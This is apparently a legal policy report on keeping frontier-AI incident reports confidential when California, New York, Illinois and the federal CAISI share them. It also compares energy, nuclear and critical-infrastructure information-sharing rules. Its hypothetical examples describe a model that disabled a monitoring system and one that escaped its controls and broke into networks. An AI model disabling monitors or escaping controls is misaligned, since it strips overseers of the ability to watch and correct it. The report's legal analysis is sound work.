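- When does it end? A company may want to withdraw consent, but withdrawal cannot make officials forget what they have read. The document should state whether they may keep using information they received earlier.

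## What keeps a shared filing confidential after it arrives

An agency that receives a copy of a company's filing answers requests for that copy under its own government's public-records law. If California refuses to give a journalist an incident report, the journalist can therefore ask CAISI for its copy under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). CAISI could not refuse on the ground that the report belongs to California, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989) that FOIA covers documents an agency has obtained and controls, including copies of court decisions.

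California's exemption covers the whole report, while FOIA has nine exemptions and requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts of a document.

### A state incident report in a federal file

Exemption 4 is the most likely protection. It covers trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". The trade-secret part won't help much. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, a guide for federal agencies, the federal appeals court in Washington limits trade secrets to the process of making a product and has refused to treat the features and performance of airbags as trade secrets. An incident report likewise describes how a model performed, so it will normally have to qualify as confidential commercial information.

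The Supreme Court made confidentiality easier to prove in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department for each store's food stamp sales. Under a 1974 precedent, an agency that withheld information companies had to file usually needed to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to get. The Court dropped that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

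The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide* tells agencies that it is enough for a company to keep its information private if the government did not indicate whether it would publish the information. If the government indicated that it would, the claim normally fails.

A report that reaches CAISI through California can still qualify for Exemption 4, because state governments count as persons under the exemption and the information can concern a business other than the one that supplied it. In *Argus Leader*, the sales figures reached the Agriculture Department through a state processor, according to the law firm MBHB's summary, *Supreme Court Expands Trade Secrets Exemption from FOIA*. But any assurance the developer received came from California, so CAISI should give its own in writing when it accepts the report.

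The word "commercial" may cause more trouble. In a case about nuclear plants, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., treated safety reports as commercial because their release could materially affect the utilities' fortunes. Another federal court held that records of medical emergencies on airline flights did not count as commercial just because the flights were. The Department of Justice also notes a 2023 ruling that information must be commercial in its nature or function, and that commercial consequences alone are not enough.

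A report that a developer's own product escaped its controls resembles the nuclear reports more than a passenger's heart attack, so CAISI would probably win a dispute over withholding it. CAISI would have a weaker case for withholding a report from a member of the public, or a bare statement that an incident happened on a certain date. An agreement between California and CAISI would not make the information commercial. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) describes a failed attempt to withhold the locations of endangered owls on the ground that a state agency had supplied them under a cooperative agreement.

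CAISI would also need evidence, because courts have rejected both companies' unsworn objections and agencies' general impressions of how an industry treats its information. A sworn statement from the developer should explain who inside the company could see the report and whether outsiders had to sign confidentiality agreements. Most courts that have considered the point also require some foreseeable harm to the company's commercial interests, so part of the old competitive-harm test has returned under another provision of FOIA.

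### Why SB 53 does not trigger Exemption 3

Exemption 3 protects information that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. It would suit incident reports better than Exemption 4, because CAISI would not have to prove that each report was commercial. SB 53 exempts these reports from disclosure, so a developer might expect it to qualify as such a statute.

SB 53 doesn't qualify under Exemption 3, because the exemption depends on what Congress has decided. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 3* explains that courts look for Congress's intention to withhold the information in the words of the statute, and that generally only federal statutes count. A statute enacted after 28 October 2009 must also cite the paragraph of FOIA that contains Exemption 3, but adding that citation to SB 53 would not be enough, because it would still be a state law.

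Even a federal law can fail to keep records confidential if it doesn't cite Exemption 3. In 2015 a court refused to let an immigration agency withhold records under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, because Congress had passed it in 2014 without that citation. A federal AI law with a confidentiality provision but no citation would have the same defect.

### Notice to the company, and protection for employees

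A federal agency normally has to tell a company before releasing information the company may want to protect. Executive Order 12600, from 1987, requires agencies to give the company a reasonable time to object and, if they overrule the objection, to explain why in writing before the release date. The company can then ask a court to block the release, as Chrysler did. An agency that has already decided to withhold a document doesn't have to notify the company.

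When a report arrives from California, the federal records office might treat the state as the submitter and notify only state officials. *Business Information*, an archived version of the Commerce Department's rule, defines a submitter as anyone outside the federal government who supplies information "directly or indirectly". That wording includes the developer, but it will help only if CAISI knows whom to contact, so the state should put the developer's contact details on the document.

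Employee reports need a different exemption because Exemption 4 protects business information, which does not include the name of the person who wrote the report. Exemption 6 protects personal privacy. If the FBI or another agency compiles the report for law enforcement, Exemption 7(D) can protect a confidential source, and Congress expressly included state agencies among those sources. CAISI would find that exemption hard to use because it does not enforce the law.

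### Federal information in a state file

A CAISI test result may have less protection under Exemption 4 than the documents the developer supplied. In a 1969 case about hearing aids, a federal court held that test data did not come from a "person" because the government had produced it, even though the devices came from outside. The argument for protecting CAISI's findings rests on later decisions that applied the exemption to government observations based directly on a company's information or products, including federal inspectors' notes on the size and sugar content of raisins.

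Other federal protections may apply while CAISI holds the result, such as classification or an exemption from FOIA granted by the laboratory's director under the law on cooperative research agreements. Neither the director's decision nor FOIA's exemptions would control a records request to a state that received the result.

The three state AI laws do little to fill the gap because their exemptions are meant for documents that companies file. The first row of the table comes from the texts published by Counsel Stack, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

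| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports the AI law exempts | Those submitted to the Office of Emergency Services "pursuant to this section" | Those submitted to the office "pursuant to this section", and any report the office transmits to another governmental entity | Those "submitted to the Agency or the Attorney General" |
| Incident report forwarded by another government | Probably not exempt | Probably not exempt in the office's hands | Probably exempt |
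| CAISI test result | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| General exemption to try instead | Trade-secret privilege, or a balance of public interests | Trade secrets, or information whose release would substantially injure the company competitively | Trade secrets and commercial information that the company claimed as confidential, if release would cause competitive harm |

Illinois has the widest wording for incident reports because it does not specify who must submit the report or under which law. A requester could argue that "submitted" must mean something narrower than "possession", the word the Illinois exemptions use for audit material held by the state. But "submitted" still describes what CAISI does when it sends Illinois a report, and the act lacks the limiting phrase that California and New York used.

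Under New York's rule, transmitted reports remain exempt only from article six of the Public Officers Law, the state's Freedom of Information Law. The exemption protects a copy that New York's office gives to the state attorney general or a city police department. New York law cannot control how CAISI or California responds to a public records request for a copy the office sends them.

New York's protection for internal-use risk summaries also appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to reports under section 1421, but the duty to file the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably correct this, since the legislature plainly meant to exempt the summaries, but the state should fix the reference before the first ones arrive. Illinois's exemption for employee reports has a similar error. It cites section 30, on how the act relates to other laws, instead of section 20.

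The general exemptions are harder to use. In New York, a company can ask for trade-secret protection when it files a document and receive notice before release, but a developer whose information arrives from CAISI has filed nothing with the state. Its best argument is that the trade-secret exemption also covers records "derived from information obtained from a commercial enterprise", which could include a test of its model. A separate state exemption covers records whose release would endanger the security of computer systems, including those of an entity that shared the information.

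New York officials cannot rely on the exemption for communications between agencies to withhold records they exchange with federal agencies. In *Town of Waterford v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* (2012), which concerned records exchanged with the federal Environmental Protection Agency, the state's highest court held that a federal body is not an "agency" under the state law.

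California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret keep it private unless that would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The state can also withhold a record if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. That test should favor withholding a report that explains how a model broke into a network. It would be harder to defend withholding a one-line conclusion that the model was more dangerous than its developer had claimed.

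The commercial exemption in Illinois's records law applies only if the company claimed that its information was confidential, so the developer's claim should accompany the test result. Section 7 of that law, printed in the Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning regulation*, also requires officials to release whatever remains after they redact the exempt parts.

### Subpoenas and court discovery

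An exemption from a records law does not necessarily stop a party to a lawsuit from getting the document. The California Public Records Act expressly does not affect litigants' discovery rights. If a company attacked by a frontier model sued the developer, it could subpoena the incident report from the Office of Emergency Services, even though a newspaper could not get it through a records request.

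The state could claim the official information privilege, which covers information that a public employee acquired in confidence. Unless a statute forbids disclosure, the judge weighs the need for secrecy against the need for the evidence. SB 53 exempts incident reports from records requests but does not forbid disclosure, so the state's claim would depend on how the judge weighed those needs. In a federal case based on federal law, the court would apply federal privilege rules and would not have to follow California's.

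A protective order is the more realistic safeguard. It can let the parties' lawyers and experts read a document while keeping it out of the public file. An agency should promise to tell the sender and the developer about a subpoena soon enough for them to request a protective order. The original sharing agreement should also include the agency's promise to resist disclosure, since an agency with no stake in the lawsuit may not bother otherwise.

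A state subpoena generally cannot compel a federal agency to release a record, so a person seeking one has to apply under the agency's own rules, named after *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951). If the agency refuses, the person can challenge the refusal in federal court.

A protective order also does not create a FOIA exemption. In *Anderson v. HHS* (1990), a federal appeals court held that documents covered by a state protective order were not "privileged" under Exemption 4. They could still qualify as trade secrets or confidential commercial information, but the agency had to show that they did.

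### Requests from legislators

FOIA's exemptions don't authorize an agency to withhold information from Congress, though the Justice Department has long treated individual members acting on their own as ordinary FOIA requesters. A congressional committee could demand the incident reports that California had sent to CAISI, and new chairs will take over the committees in January 2027. The Constitution protects members from being sued over what they say about a report in a hearing, so CAISI should ask the committee for confidential treatment before handing one over.

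A report sent to the California Legislature also comes under a different public records law. SB 53 exempts reports only from the California Public Records Act, but the Legislative Open Records Act governs the Legislature's records. That act has its own exemptions, but the Office of Emergency Services should settle which one applies before it sends an unredacted report. A redacted copy would be enough for most oversight.

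### Legal privilege

A developer can lose attorney-client privilege over information even if the information never becomes public. If the developer gives California its lawyers' analysis of an incident, a person suing the company may argue that it waived the privilege by sharing the analysis with an outsider. Companies sometimes answer that they waived it only for the government, a theory known as selective waiver.

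The Department of Justice cites one case in which this worked, *McDonnell Douglas v. EEOC* (1996), where a federal court in Missouri held that a company's disclosure to a federal agency was only a limited waiver. But most appeals courts have rejected the limited-waiver theory. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, did so in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), even though the government had promised confidentiality. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, left open the possibility in *In re Steinhardt Partners* (1993) that a confidentiality agreement could limit the waiver.

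Developers report facts on state incident forms, so they can comply without including their lawyers' advice. An official who sees privileged advice attached to a filing should ask about it before passing it on. A second transfer would worsen the company's position, and the recipient probably needs only the facts.

### Leaks and cyberattacks

The need-to-know rules in the state AI laws bind the agency that receives the filing from the developer, and they mainly concern internal-use summaries. They don't require a federal agency that later receives the filing to limit access to it or tell the developer about a breach. State breach-notification laws mostly concern personal information, such as Social Security numbers. A developer might therefore have no statutory right to learn that a hacker had copied a report on its model.

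Regulators sometimes fail to keep filings confidential. In 2016, hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and stole unpublished earnings announcements, which traders used to make money. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court described evidence that the California attorney general's office had accidentally exposed on its website nearly 2,000 charity donor lists that it had promised to keep private.

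A report on how an unreleased model breaks into networks would attract more capable thieves than a donor list would. The sender should ask which system will hold the document, who can open it and whether outside contractors run the system. If the answers are unsatisfactory, letting the recipient read the document under supervision is safer than sending a copy.

### Whether sharing weakens the claim to secrecy

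Sharing a filing in confidence with another government should not make it public. In *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), a federal appeals court held that giving a memorandum to a member of Congress did not waive a FOIA exemption. The same court held in *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001) that the government could withhold photographs it had shown to foreign diplomats at the United Nations but had not released to the public.

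Selective disclosure to private parties is riskier. In *North Dakota ex rel. Olson v. Andrus* (1978), the Interior Department had given documents to an environmental group and then withheld them from North Dakota. The court held that the department had waived the exemption.

Whether a filing stays confidential can also depend on what the government tells the company submitting it. In a 2021 case involving the Humane Society, a court found that an Agriculture Department notice had disclaimed confidentiality. In the notice, the department warned that certain information might go to other agencies and to outsiders, including the media where there was a legitimate public interest. A notice to AI developers should separate sharing with other governments from public release, stating that officials may share a report with named governments in confidence and will not release it to the public unless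 the law requires it. A developer's written consent should make the same distinction, because in *Herrick v. Garvey* (2002) an appeals court concluded that documents are no longer secret if their owner lets the government lend or release them to the public.

Under California Government Code section 7921.505, disclosing an exempt record to a member of the public can waive the exemption, but sharing it with a governmental agency that agrees to keep it confidential does not. Only people whom the head of that agency authorizes in writing may see the record. CAISI cannot promise to ignore FOIA, so it should promise to claim every exemption that applies.

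An unprotected transfer could also destroy the company's trade secret. The Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that disclosing a secret to people with no duty to protect it ends the owner's property right.

### What the sender should do first

1. Find out which records law covers the recipient, and write down the exemption that will protect this document there. "Confidential under SB 53" is not an answer for a federal agency.
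2. Ask the developer which passages it keeps private and how. A sworn statement is worth getting now if a request is likely.
3. Remove what the recipient doesn't need, especially legal advice, employees' identities and instructions that would help an attacker.
4. Get a written assurance of confidentiality from the recipient, with the names of the people who may read the document.
5. Put the developer's contact details and its claim of confidentiality on every copy.
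6. Require prompt notice of a records request, subpoena, legislative demand or breach. The developer should hear at the same time as the sender.
7. Agree on whether the recipient may pass the document on, and repeat these steps for the next recipient if it may.

### One report from California to New York

In March 2027, a developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services that its model disabled a monitoring system. The report is exempt from the California Public Records Act as soon as the office receives it. The office wants to know whether other models behave the same way. After CAISI agrees in writing to keep the report confidential, the office sends it a copy under SB 53's transmission clause.

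Once the report is at CAISI, the state exemption no longer protects it. FOIA's Exemption 4 probably protects the technical account, and the Trade Secrets Act binds CAISI's staff. If a journalist requests the report and CAISI is considering releasing it, CAISI should notify the developer as well as California.

Suppose a developer's report to New York describes an incident differently from its report to California. New York asks CAISI for the California report, and CAISI sends it after getting the developer's written consent. New York's AI law exempts the report the developer filed there from public disclosure, but probably not the copy from CAISI. To withhold that copy, the New York office would have to rely on the state's general exemptions for trade secrets, competitive injury and computer security.

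If the office passes the California version to New York's attorney general, the attorney general's copy may have better protection than the office's, because New York's AI law exempts "any report transmitted from the office". The office can avoid this by asking the developer to file the California version in New York as an amendment to its original report. The law would then exempt the office's copy too, because the developer would have submitted it under that law.

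## How energy regulators share confidential information

Federal and state officials have regulated the same electricity companies since the 1930s, and federal law now has fairly detailed rules for how they share those companies' confidential information. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and wholesale sales, such as a power plant's sale to a utility. State utility commissions set the retail rates that households pay and oversee local distribution lines.

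Federal and state regulators both help keep electricity reliable. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, FERC oversees reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, but the section doesn't let it order anyone to build a power plant or a transmission line. States can act to keep their own electricity service safe and reliable, as long as their actions don't conflict with a federal standard.

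A state commission may therefore need information that a federal agency holds. For example, a utility might ask to charge its customers for a wall around a substation. The state commission decides whether the expense is prudent, but FERC may have the study showing what would happen if the substation failed.

No single rule covers everything a state might want. The table compares four arrangements.

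| | Grid-security information | Regulatory reports and company books | Wholesale market data | Nuclear shipment notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives it to the state? | FERC | FERC gives reports; the company opens its books | The grid operator | The company shipping the material |
| Is sharing compulsory? | No | Yes, within limits | Yes, once the state commission qualifies | Yes |
| Does the company hear first? | Normally, at least five business days before | No notice rule for FERC's reports; the company receives any order to open its books | Yes, within two business days of the request | The company sends the notice itself |
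| Main protection | A federal ban on release under state records laws, and a non-disclosure agreement | A federal ban on publishing trade secrets from company books | A certification that FERC has reviewed | Federal rules that bind state officials directly |

### How information becomes CEII

FERC's category for grid-security information is critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII), under 18 CFR 388.113 (FERC, *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)*, 2020). It mainly covers engineering, vulnerability or design details that could help someone plan an attack. A study of which equipment an attacker would have to destroy to shut down a substation would probably qualify, but the substation's location alone would not.

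The category extends beyond electricity. FERC rejected a request to exclude gas and other non-electric information in Order 833, published as *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016). Excluding that information would have left a gap in protection, because an attacker could cause a blackout by cutting the gas pipelines that supply power plants.

A company that wants CEII treatment must explain why the information qualifies and how long the protection should last. It must also mark the sensitive pages and, where practicable, file a public version without them. FERC keeps the document non-public from the day it arrives, and its CEII Coordinator later decides whether the document meets the definition. The Coordinator makes the same decision about FERC's own analyses after consulting the office that wrote them. The Energy Department can also designate CEII under a separate rule,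 which is reproduced on FindLaw.

Because protection is automatic on arrival, a company can file safely without first having to show that its information qualifies. But this also makes it easy to claim protection for too much. FERC reported in 2016 that it received more than 7,000 documents a year marked as critical energy infrastructure information, and Powerex, an electricity trading company, warned that companies might mark too much.

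A designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. After a designation lapses, FERC keeps the document non-public until the Coordinator decides to remove the protection, so a document could stay secret for longer than five years only because nobody has reviewed it. Before the Coordinator removes the protection, the company has at least five business days to comment, and it can appeal.

### The ban on release under state records laws

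Section 215A(d) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in December 2015, exempts CEII from the federal Freedom of Information Act. It also forbids state, local and tribal authorities to release CEII under their own public-records laws. A document containing CEII therefore stays protected when FERC shares it with a state commission, without needing a matching exemption in state law.

Before 2015, FERC relied on non-disclosure agreements signed by state employees to protect the confidential information it shared with state agencies. During the Order 833 proceeding, a group of transmission customers described the state agency agreement as an attempt to secure confidentiality by contract. The group argued that FERC could drop it because a federal statute now overrode state records laws. Its account of the old problem is persuasive, since an employee's signature would not obviously excuse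 an agency from a state law requiring disclosure. A federal statute can excuse the agency, and in *Reno v. Condon* (2000) the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that restricts states' release of drivers' personal information.

FERC still uses a separate state form. The form is useful because the statute prevents release to the public but does not require a state employee to report a breach, return a document or use it for only one purpose.

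The ban also has limits that matter to a state commission:

- It covers only information that a federal agency generated or received. If a utility gives a vulnerability study to its state commission and to no federal agency, state law alone protects it.
- FERC staff must take custody of the information. Order 833 excludes documents that they read but leave with the company, according to ISO-NE's *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026), which New England's grid operator filed with five other operators and eight utilities. A company that insists on supervised viewing therefore gives up CEII status for what FERC staff see.
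- It applies to laws "requiring public disclosure", which do not obviously include a subpoena in a lawsuit.
- Nothing in section 215A lets an agency withhold CEII from Congress.

Congress also barred lawsuits against people and agencies for sharing or receiving CEII in accordance with the statute. This gives cautious officials one less reason to refuse, though the statute does not require anyone to share.

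### How a state commission gets CEII

FERC can offer CEII to a state on its own initiative. The director of a FERC office consults the CEII Coordinator and then decides whether to share. The recipient must sign an agreement, and FERC can add restrictions for a particular document.

FERC normally notifies the company at least five business days before sharing its information. It can skip advance notice if it is sharing the information for law enforcement, to keep infrastructure secure or to deal with a threat, or if notice is impracticable or the need is urgent. It must then tell the company as soon as practicable. This lets officials act in an emergency while ensuring that the company eventually learns who has its information.

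A state employee can also ask for CEII, but has to do more than a federal employee. The federal employee signs an acknowledgement that their agency will protect the document and refer any records requests to FERC. The state employee has to explain in detail why their work depends on the information and whether other information would do. The Coordinator weighs that need against the document's sensitivity.

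FERC gives the company at least five business days to comment on the request. If FERC decides to release the document anyway, it must answer the company's objections and wait at least another five business days before releasing it. If FERC refuses the request, the state employee has 20 business days to appeal to FERC's General Counsel. Once FERC has verified a requester, the verification lasts for the rest of the calendar year.

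### What the state employee signs

FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2025), the form for states, addresses most of the problems that can arise after information is shared.

Critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII) is "on loan" from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to the state agency, which must return it when FERC asks. Each employee who needs it signs a separate nondisclosure agreement and may discuss it only with people whom FERC has approved to receive the same information. A state engineer can use a CEII study to advise commissioners who haven't signed, but can't disclose the study to them. The state commission can therefore act on the study's conclusion while fewer people see the details.

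Employees may use the information only for the purpose they gave in the request. They must tell FERC immediately if anyone asks for it under a records law. They must report a breach within two business days and describe what they are doing about it within five. They must return or destroy the information within 15 days of a written request from FERC, and they must return it before they leave the agency.

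FERC can audit an employee's compliance and ask how they store the information. An employee who breaks the agreement could lose the right to appear before FERC, and the form warns of possible criminal fines of up to $25,000 a day.

Anyone copying the form should check its cross-references. It allows recipients to keep notes "in accordance with Paragraph 7", but that paragraph covers whom they may talk to, and the rule on notes is in paragraph 14.

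### Reports, company books and examiners

Much of the information a state commission needs is unrelated to sabotage. For example, it may want FERC's findings on a utility's accounts, or the cost of power the utility bought from a sister company.

Under Section 209(c) of the Act, as reproduced in FindLaw's *16 U.S.C. § 824h*, FERC "shall make available" information and reports that may help states regulate utilities. FERC may also lend its rate and valuation experts to a state as witnesses if the state pays their salaries and travel costs. This helps a commission that has the right documents but no one qualified to explain them at a hearing.

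The duty to share under section 209(c) is much stronger than CEII's voluntary system, but the provision does not specify who decides whether a report would help a state, and it sets no confidentiality terms. FERC has a good argument that the provision supplies the legal authority the Trade Secrets Act requires, but a state would still need to settle how it will protect the report.

Under section 301(b), as published in FindLaw's *16 U.S.C. § 825*, nobody at FERC may divulge what they learn from examining a company's books unless the Commission or a court directs them to. Together, the two provisions leave the decision to the Commission. An examiner who notices something odd in a utility's accounts can't decide alone to tell the state commission, but FERC can direct the examiner to do so.

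A state commission can sometimes get information without asking FERC. Under section 201(g), it can issue a written order to examine the books of an electric utility it regulates, wherever those books are. It can also examine the books of certain wholesale generators that sell to the utility, and of their affiliates. The examination must be necessary for the commission's regulatory work.

Section 201(g) is useful when a utility's parent company keeps its records in another state and claims that the state commission has no power over them. A federal district court in the commission's state can enforce the commission's order to produce the records. In return, the commission may not publicly disclose trade secrets or sensitive commercial information. Because Congress included this restriction in the same provision, the company can't defeat the order just by pointing out that its records are confidential.

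### How a state commission gets bids from PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Power plants submit offers to sell electricity, and a plant's rivals could profit from knowing what it plans to charge. PJM publishes the offers about four months later without identifying the plants. A state commission that suspects a particular company of driving up prices needs to know which plants made which offers, and probably needs to know sooner.

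Section 18.17.4 of PJM's Operating Agreement (July 2025 version) requires PJM to give confidential information to a state commission that has qualified to receive it. The commission first certifies to FERC that it can keep the information confidential. Companies can challenge the certification at that point, but a company that loses can't raise the same objection to later requests unless circumstances have changed.

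| Step | Time allowed | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The state commission files its certification with FERC | Companies have 14 days from FERC's public notice to protest; the state has 7 days to respond | After 90 days from filing, the certification counts as approved |
| PJM tells the affected company about a request for its data | 2 business days after receiving the request | PJM still may not release the data before the end of the fourth business day without the company's consent |
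| The company or PJM objects and asks for a conference | 4 business days after PJM receives the request | The request goes ahead |
| PJM supplies the data | 5 business days after receiving the request | PJM must give the state a written schedule for anything that isn't ready |
| If the conference fails, the company or PJM complains to FERC | 10 business days after written notice that the conference is over | Without a complaint, PJM must respond promptly; if FERC doesn't act on a complaint within 90 days, the complaint counts as denied |
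| The state challenges the "confidential" label | 10 business days after receiving the data | The label stays |

If PJM receives a request on Monday 3 May 2027, it must tell the company by Wednesday. The company has until Friday to object. If it doesn't object, PJM should supply the data by Monday 10 May.

A determined company can delay disclosure for months. It might ask for a conference on 7 May, end it on 12 May and complain to FERC on 26 May. If FERC did not act within 90 days, PJM's obligation to respond to the state's request would begin on 24 August. That is a long wait for a commission investigating summer prices, but the 90-day limit stops a company from blocking a request indefinitely by filing a complaint that FERC never decides.

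The agreement also allows the company only three objections: that the state can no longer protect the information, that the request is unduly burdensome, or that exceptional circumstances would make disclosure harmful. It presumes that ordinary wholesale market data doesn't meet the exceptional circumstances test, and that personnel files, internal emails and company memos do. These presumptions mean FERC doesn't have to decide afresh whether each bid is too sensitive for a state to see.

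State officials may not know enough to write a useful request. PJM staff can therefore describe confidential information to them in conversation, without naming the company or giving them anything in writing. PJM must tell the company what it disclosed within one business day. After telling the company, PJM must name it to the state within two business days of the conversation. The officials can then decide whether to ask for the documents.

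The state commission gives PJM a list of the people who may see the information and updates it every 90 days as needed. The commission's own procedures must ensure that everyone on the list agrees to keep the information confidential, but only outside contractors have to sign PJM's non-disclosure agreement. The commission may not pass the information on unless FERC orders it to.

If someone leaks the information, the commission must promptly tell PJM, which tells the company. PJM must then cut off the commission's access unless the leak didn't harm the company or there is a similarly good reason not to. To regain access, the commission must show FERC that it has fixed the problem, and its new certification counts as approved if FERC doesn't act within 60 days. PJM or the company can also seek an order to stop the breach and get the information back.

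The company can't recover its losses from the commission or its employees under this section, although contractors have no such immunity. The threat of losing access is probably more effective than the threat of damages, because a commission that regularly needs market data depends on that access. A state might also never join a system that exposed it to large damages claims.

FERC can get the same data much more easily. PJM must supply what FERC requests by the deadline FERC sets, without a certification or a waiting period for the company.

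A separate episode at PJM shows why it helps to settle permission in advance. In early January 2014, with extreme weather forecast, PJM wanted to share operating information with the operators of gas pipelines that supply power plants. According to FERC (2014), PJM reported that its confidentiality clause prohibited this without prior authorization. The current agreement lets PJM share such information with them to keep service reliable, so it no longer has to seek permission before a storm.

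### Notices of nuclear shipments

Governors need to know when nuclear waste or used reactor fuel will cross their states, but a leaked schedule could help someone attack the shipment. In 1980 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to require advance notice. Under 10 CFR 71.97 and 73.37, the company responsible for the shipment writes directly to the governor or an official the governor has chosen.

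Because the company notifies the state directly, the state doesn't depend on the NRC to decide what to pass on or to pass it on in time. Each state also has a designated official, so the company knows where to send a sensitive document.

For nuclear waste and smaller quantities of used fuel, the company must mail the notice at least seven days before the week in which it expects the shipment to leave. A notice sent another way must arrive at least four days before that week. If the shipment is delayed, the company must telephone the governor's office.

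The stricter rule, section 73.37, covers larger quantities of used fuel. State officials who receive the schedule must protect it under the NRC's rules for Safeguards Information, a category of sensitive but unclassified security information. The NRC doesn't regulate those officials the way it regulates a power company, but this duty applies to them directly, even if they haven't signed an agreement.

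The schedule must stay protected until at least ten days after the shipment enters the state or starts within it. For a series of related shipments, the ten days run from the last one, because the timing of the first could reveal when the others will travel. When secrecy ends therefore depends on when the danger passes, which makes more sense for a schedule than CEII's five-year limit would.

### Leaks and complaints

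In the best-known leak of grid-security information, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2014 that, according to a confidential FERC analysis, attackers could black out most of the country by disabling nine substations. The Energy Department's inspector general reviewed how FERC protected such information and reported serious weaknesses in January 2015.

Later that year, Congress required sanctions for FERC commissioners and staff who knowingly and willfully disclose CEII without authorization. RTO Insider's *FERC OKs Information Security, FOIA Rules* describes the 2015 provisions as both vindicating and rebuking former FERC chairman Jon Wellinghoff, who had campaigned to draw attention to the grid's vulnerability. A rule restricting only state recipients would not have addressed the weaknesses the inspector general found.

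Contractors are another risk. In 2022 hackers stole data from Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm that works for power companies, exposing transmission data and model files from several utility projects. The petition that ISO-NE and the other companies filed in June 2026 cites this and other attacks but doesn't identify a state commission as the source of any leak. That is mildly reassuring about the states, but the petition is mostly about information that companies exchange with each other, so the petitioners had little reason to look for state leaks.

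The petitioners want FERC to make people who receive CEII confirm that they are following specific security standards. FERC's general agreement doesn't require an officer of the recipient's organization to confirm this. The state form has the same weakness because it allows FERC to audit a state employee but doesn't require it to, so the employee might sign and never be checked.

The petitioners also complain that FERC has summarily dismissed grid operators' objections to poorly justified requests. They give no examples or figures, so it is hard to judge whether FERC was wrong. Notice and a chance to object clearly don't give grid operators a veto. The petitioners would prefer people to ask the grid operator first, with FERC acting more like an appeals body. That could catch weak requests earlier, but it would also give the first decision to organizations that may not want to share.

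Demand for CEII is growing quickly. New York's grid operator alone has recently handled between 1,421 and 2,461 requests a year, mostly related to connecting new projects to the grid. FERC was receiving about 200 a year in 2016. The two organizations run separate processes, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but reviewing each request in detail is harder at New York's volume.

The petitioners argue that a CEII label offers little more protection than an ordinary confidentiality label, while exposing people who mishandle the information to heavier penalties. Companies therefore have a reason to mark a document "confidential" even when it should be labeled CEII. The petitioners may be right about documents that grid operators and power companies exchange among themselves. But they understate the value of the CEII label once a state agency has a copy, because the federal ban on release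 under state records laws applies to CEII and not to everything a company calls confidential.

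## How cybersecurity, banking, chemical and drug regulators share

Federal agencies outside the energy sector also hold confidential company information that states want, and each has its own rules for sharing it. The rules must specify who may receive the information, on what conditions, and what the recipient may do with it. They must also protect it from state public-records requests and penalize misuse.

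The rules differ most on how states may use the data they receive. A state may use a company's confidential data from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to enforce state law, but it generally may not use data from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to regulate the company. CISA, which is unrelated to CAISI, is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect computer networks and essential services.

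### PCII and the company's consent

Companies that run power plants, water systems and similar facilities know best where they are vulnerable. According to a 2004 Homeland Security notice in the Federal Register, companies had withheld this information from the government for years because they feared it would become public. Congress had tried to remove that fear in 2002 by creating a category called protected critical infrastructure information (PCII).

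A company gets the protection by volunteering information about the security of critical infrastructure, with a short written statement that it expects confidentiality. The statute, as printed in the U.S. Code (2024), then exempts the information from the federal Freedom of Information Act. If a federal agency gives the information to a state, the statute also exempts it from the state's records laws, much as CEII is exempt.

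Homeland Security's regulation, *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (eCFR, 2006), protects a submission as soon as it arrives. A program manager at CISA later decides whether it qualifies. If the manager approves it, the protection lasts until the company asks to end it or the program office finds that the information was customarily public when the company submitted it.

A state normally has to sign an arrangement with the program manager before it receives any information. In it, the state accepts that the federal protection overrides its own records laws and promises to raise every available legal defense against disclosure. It also agrees to deal with leaks by its employees and contractors under its criminal law or its code of conduct. Each participating agency appoints an officer who regularly checks how the agency handles the information.

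A state that wants to pass PCII to a new recipient asks the program manager to get the company's written consent, so one office can track who has the information.

A state may use Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) only to protect infrastructure or to pursue a crime. Using it for any other regulatory purpose requires written consent from both the program manager and the company. If the company submitted the information in good faith, neither a government nor a private party may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent.

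These limits apply only to the protected copy, so the state can still get the same facts another way. For example, a state regulator with the power to demand a utility's security assessment can still do so, and can use that copy however state law allows. A company also can't satisfy a federal reporting duty by volunteering the information as PCII.

In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009), the California First Amendment Coalition had asked the county for its digital base map. The county argued that federal law barred the release because Homeland Security had accepted the map as PCII. A California appeals court held that the ban on disclosure applies only to governments that receive PCII from the federal government, so an agency can't make its own records confidential by submitting them to Homeland Security.

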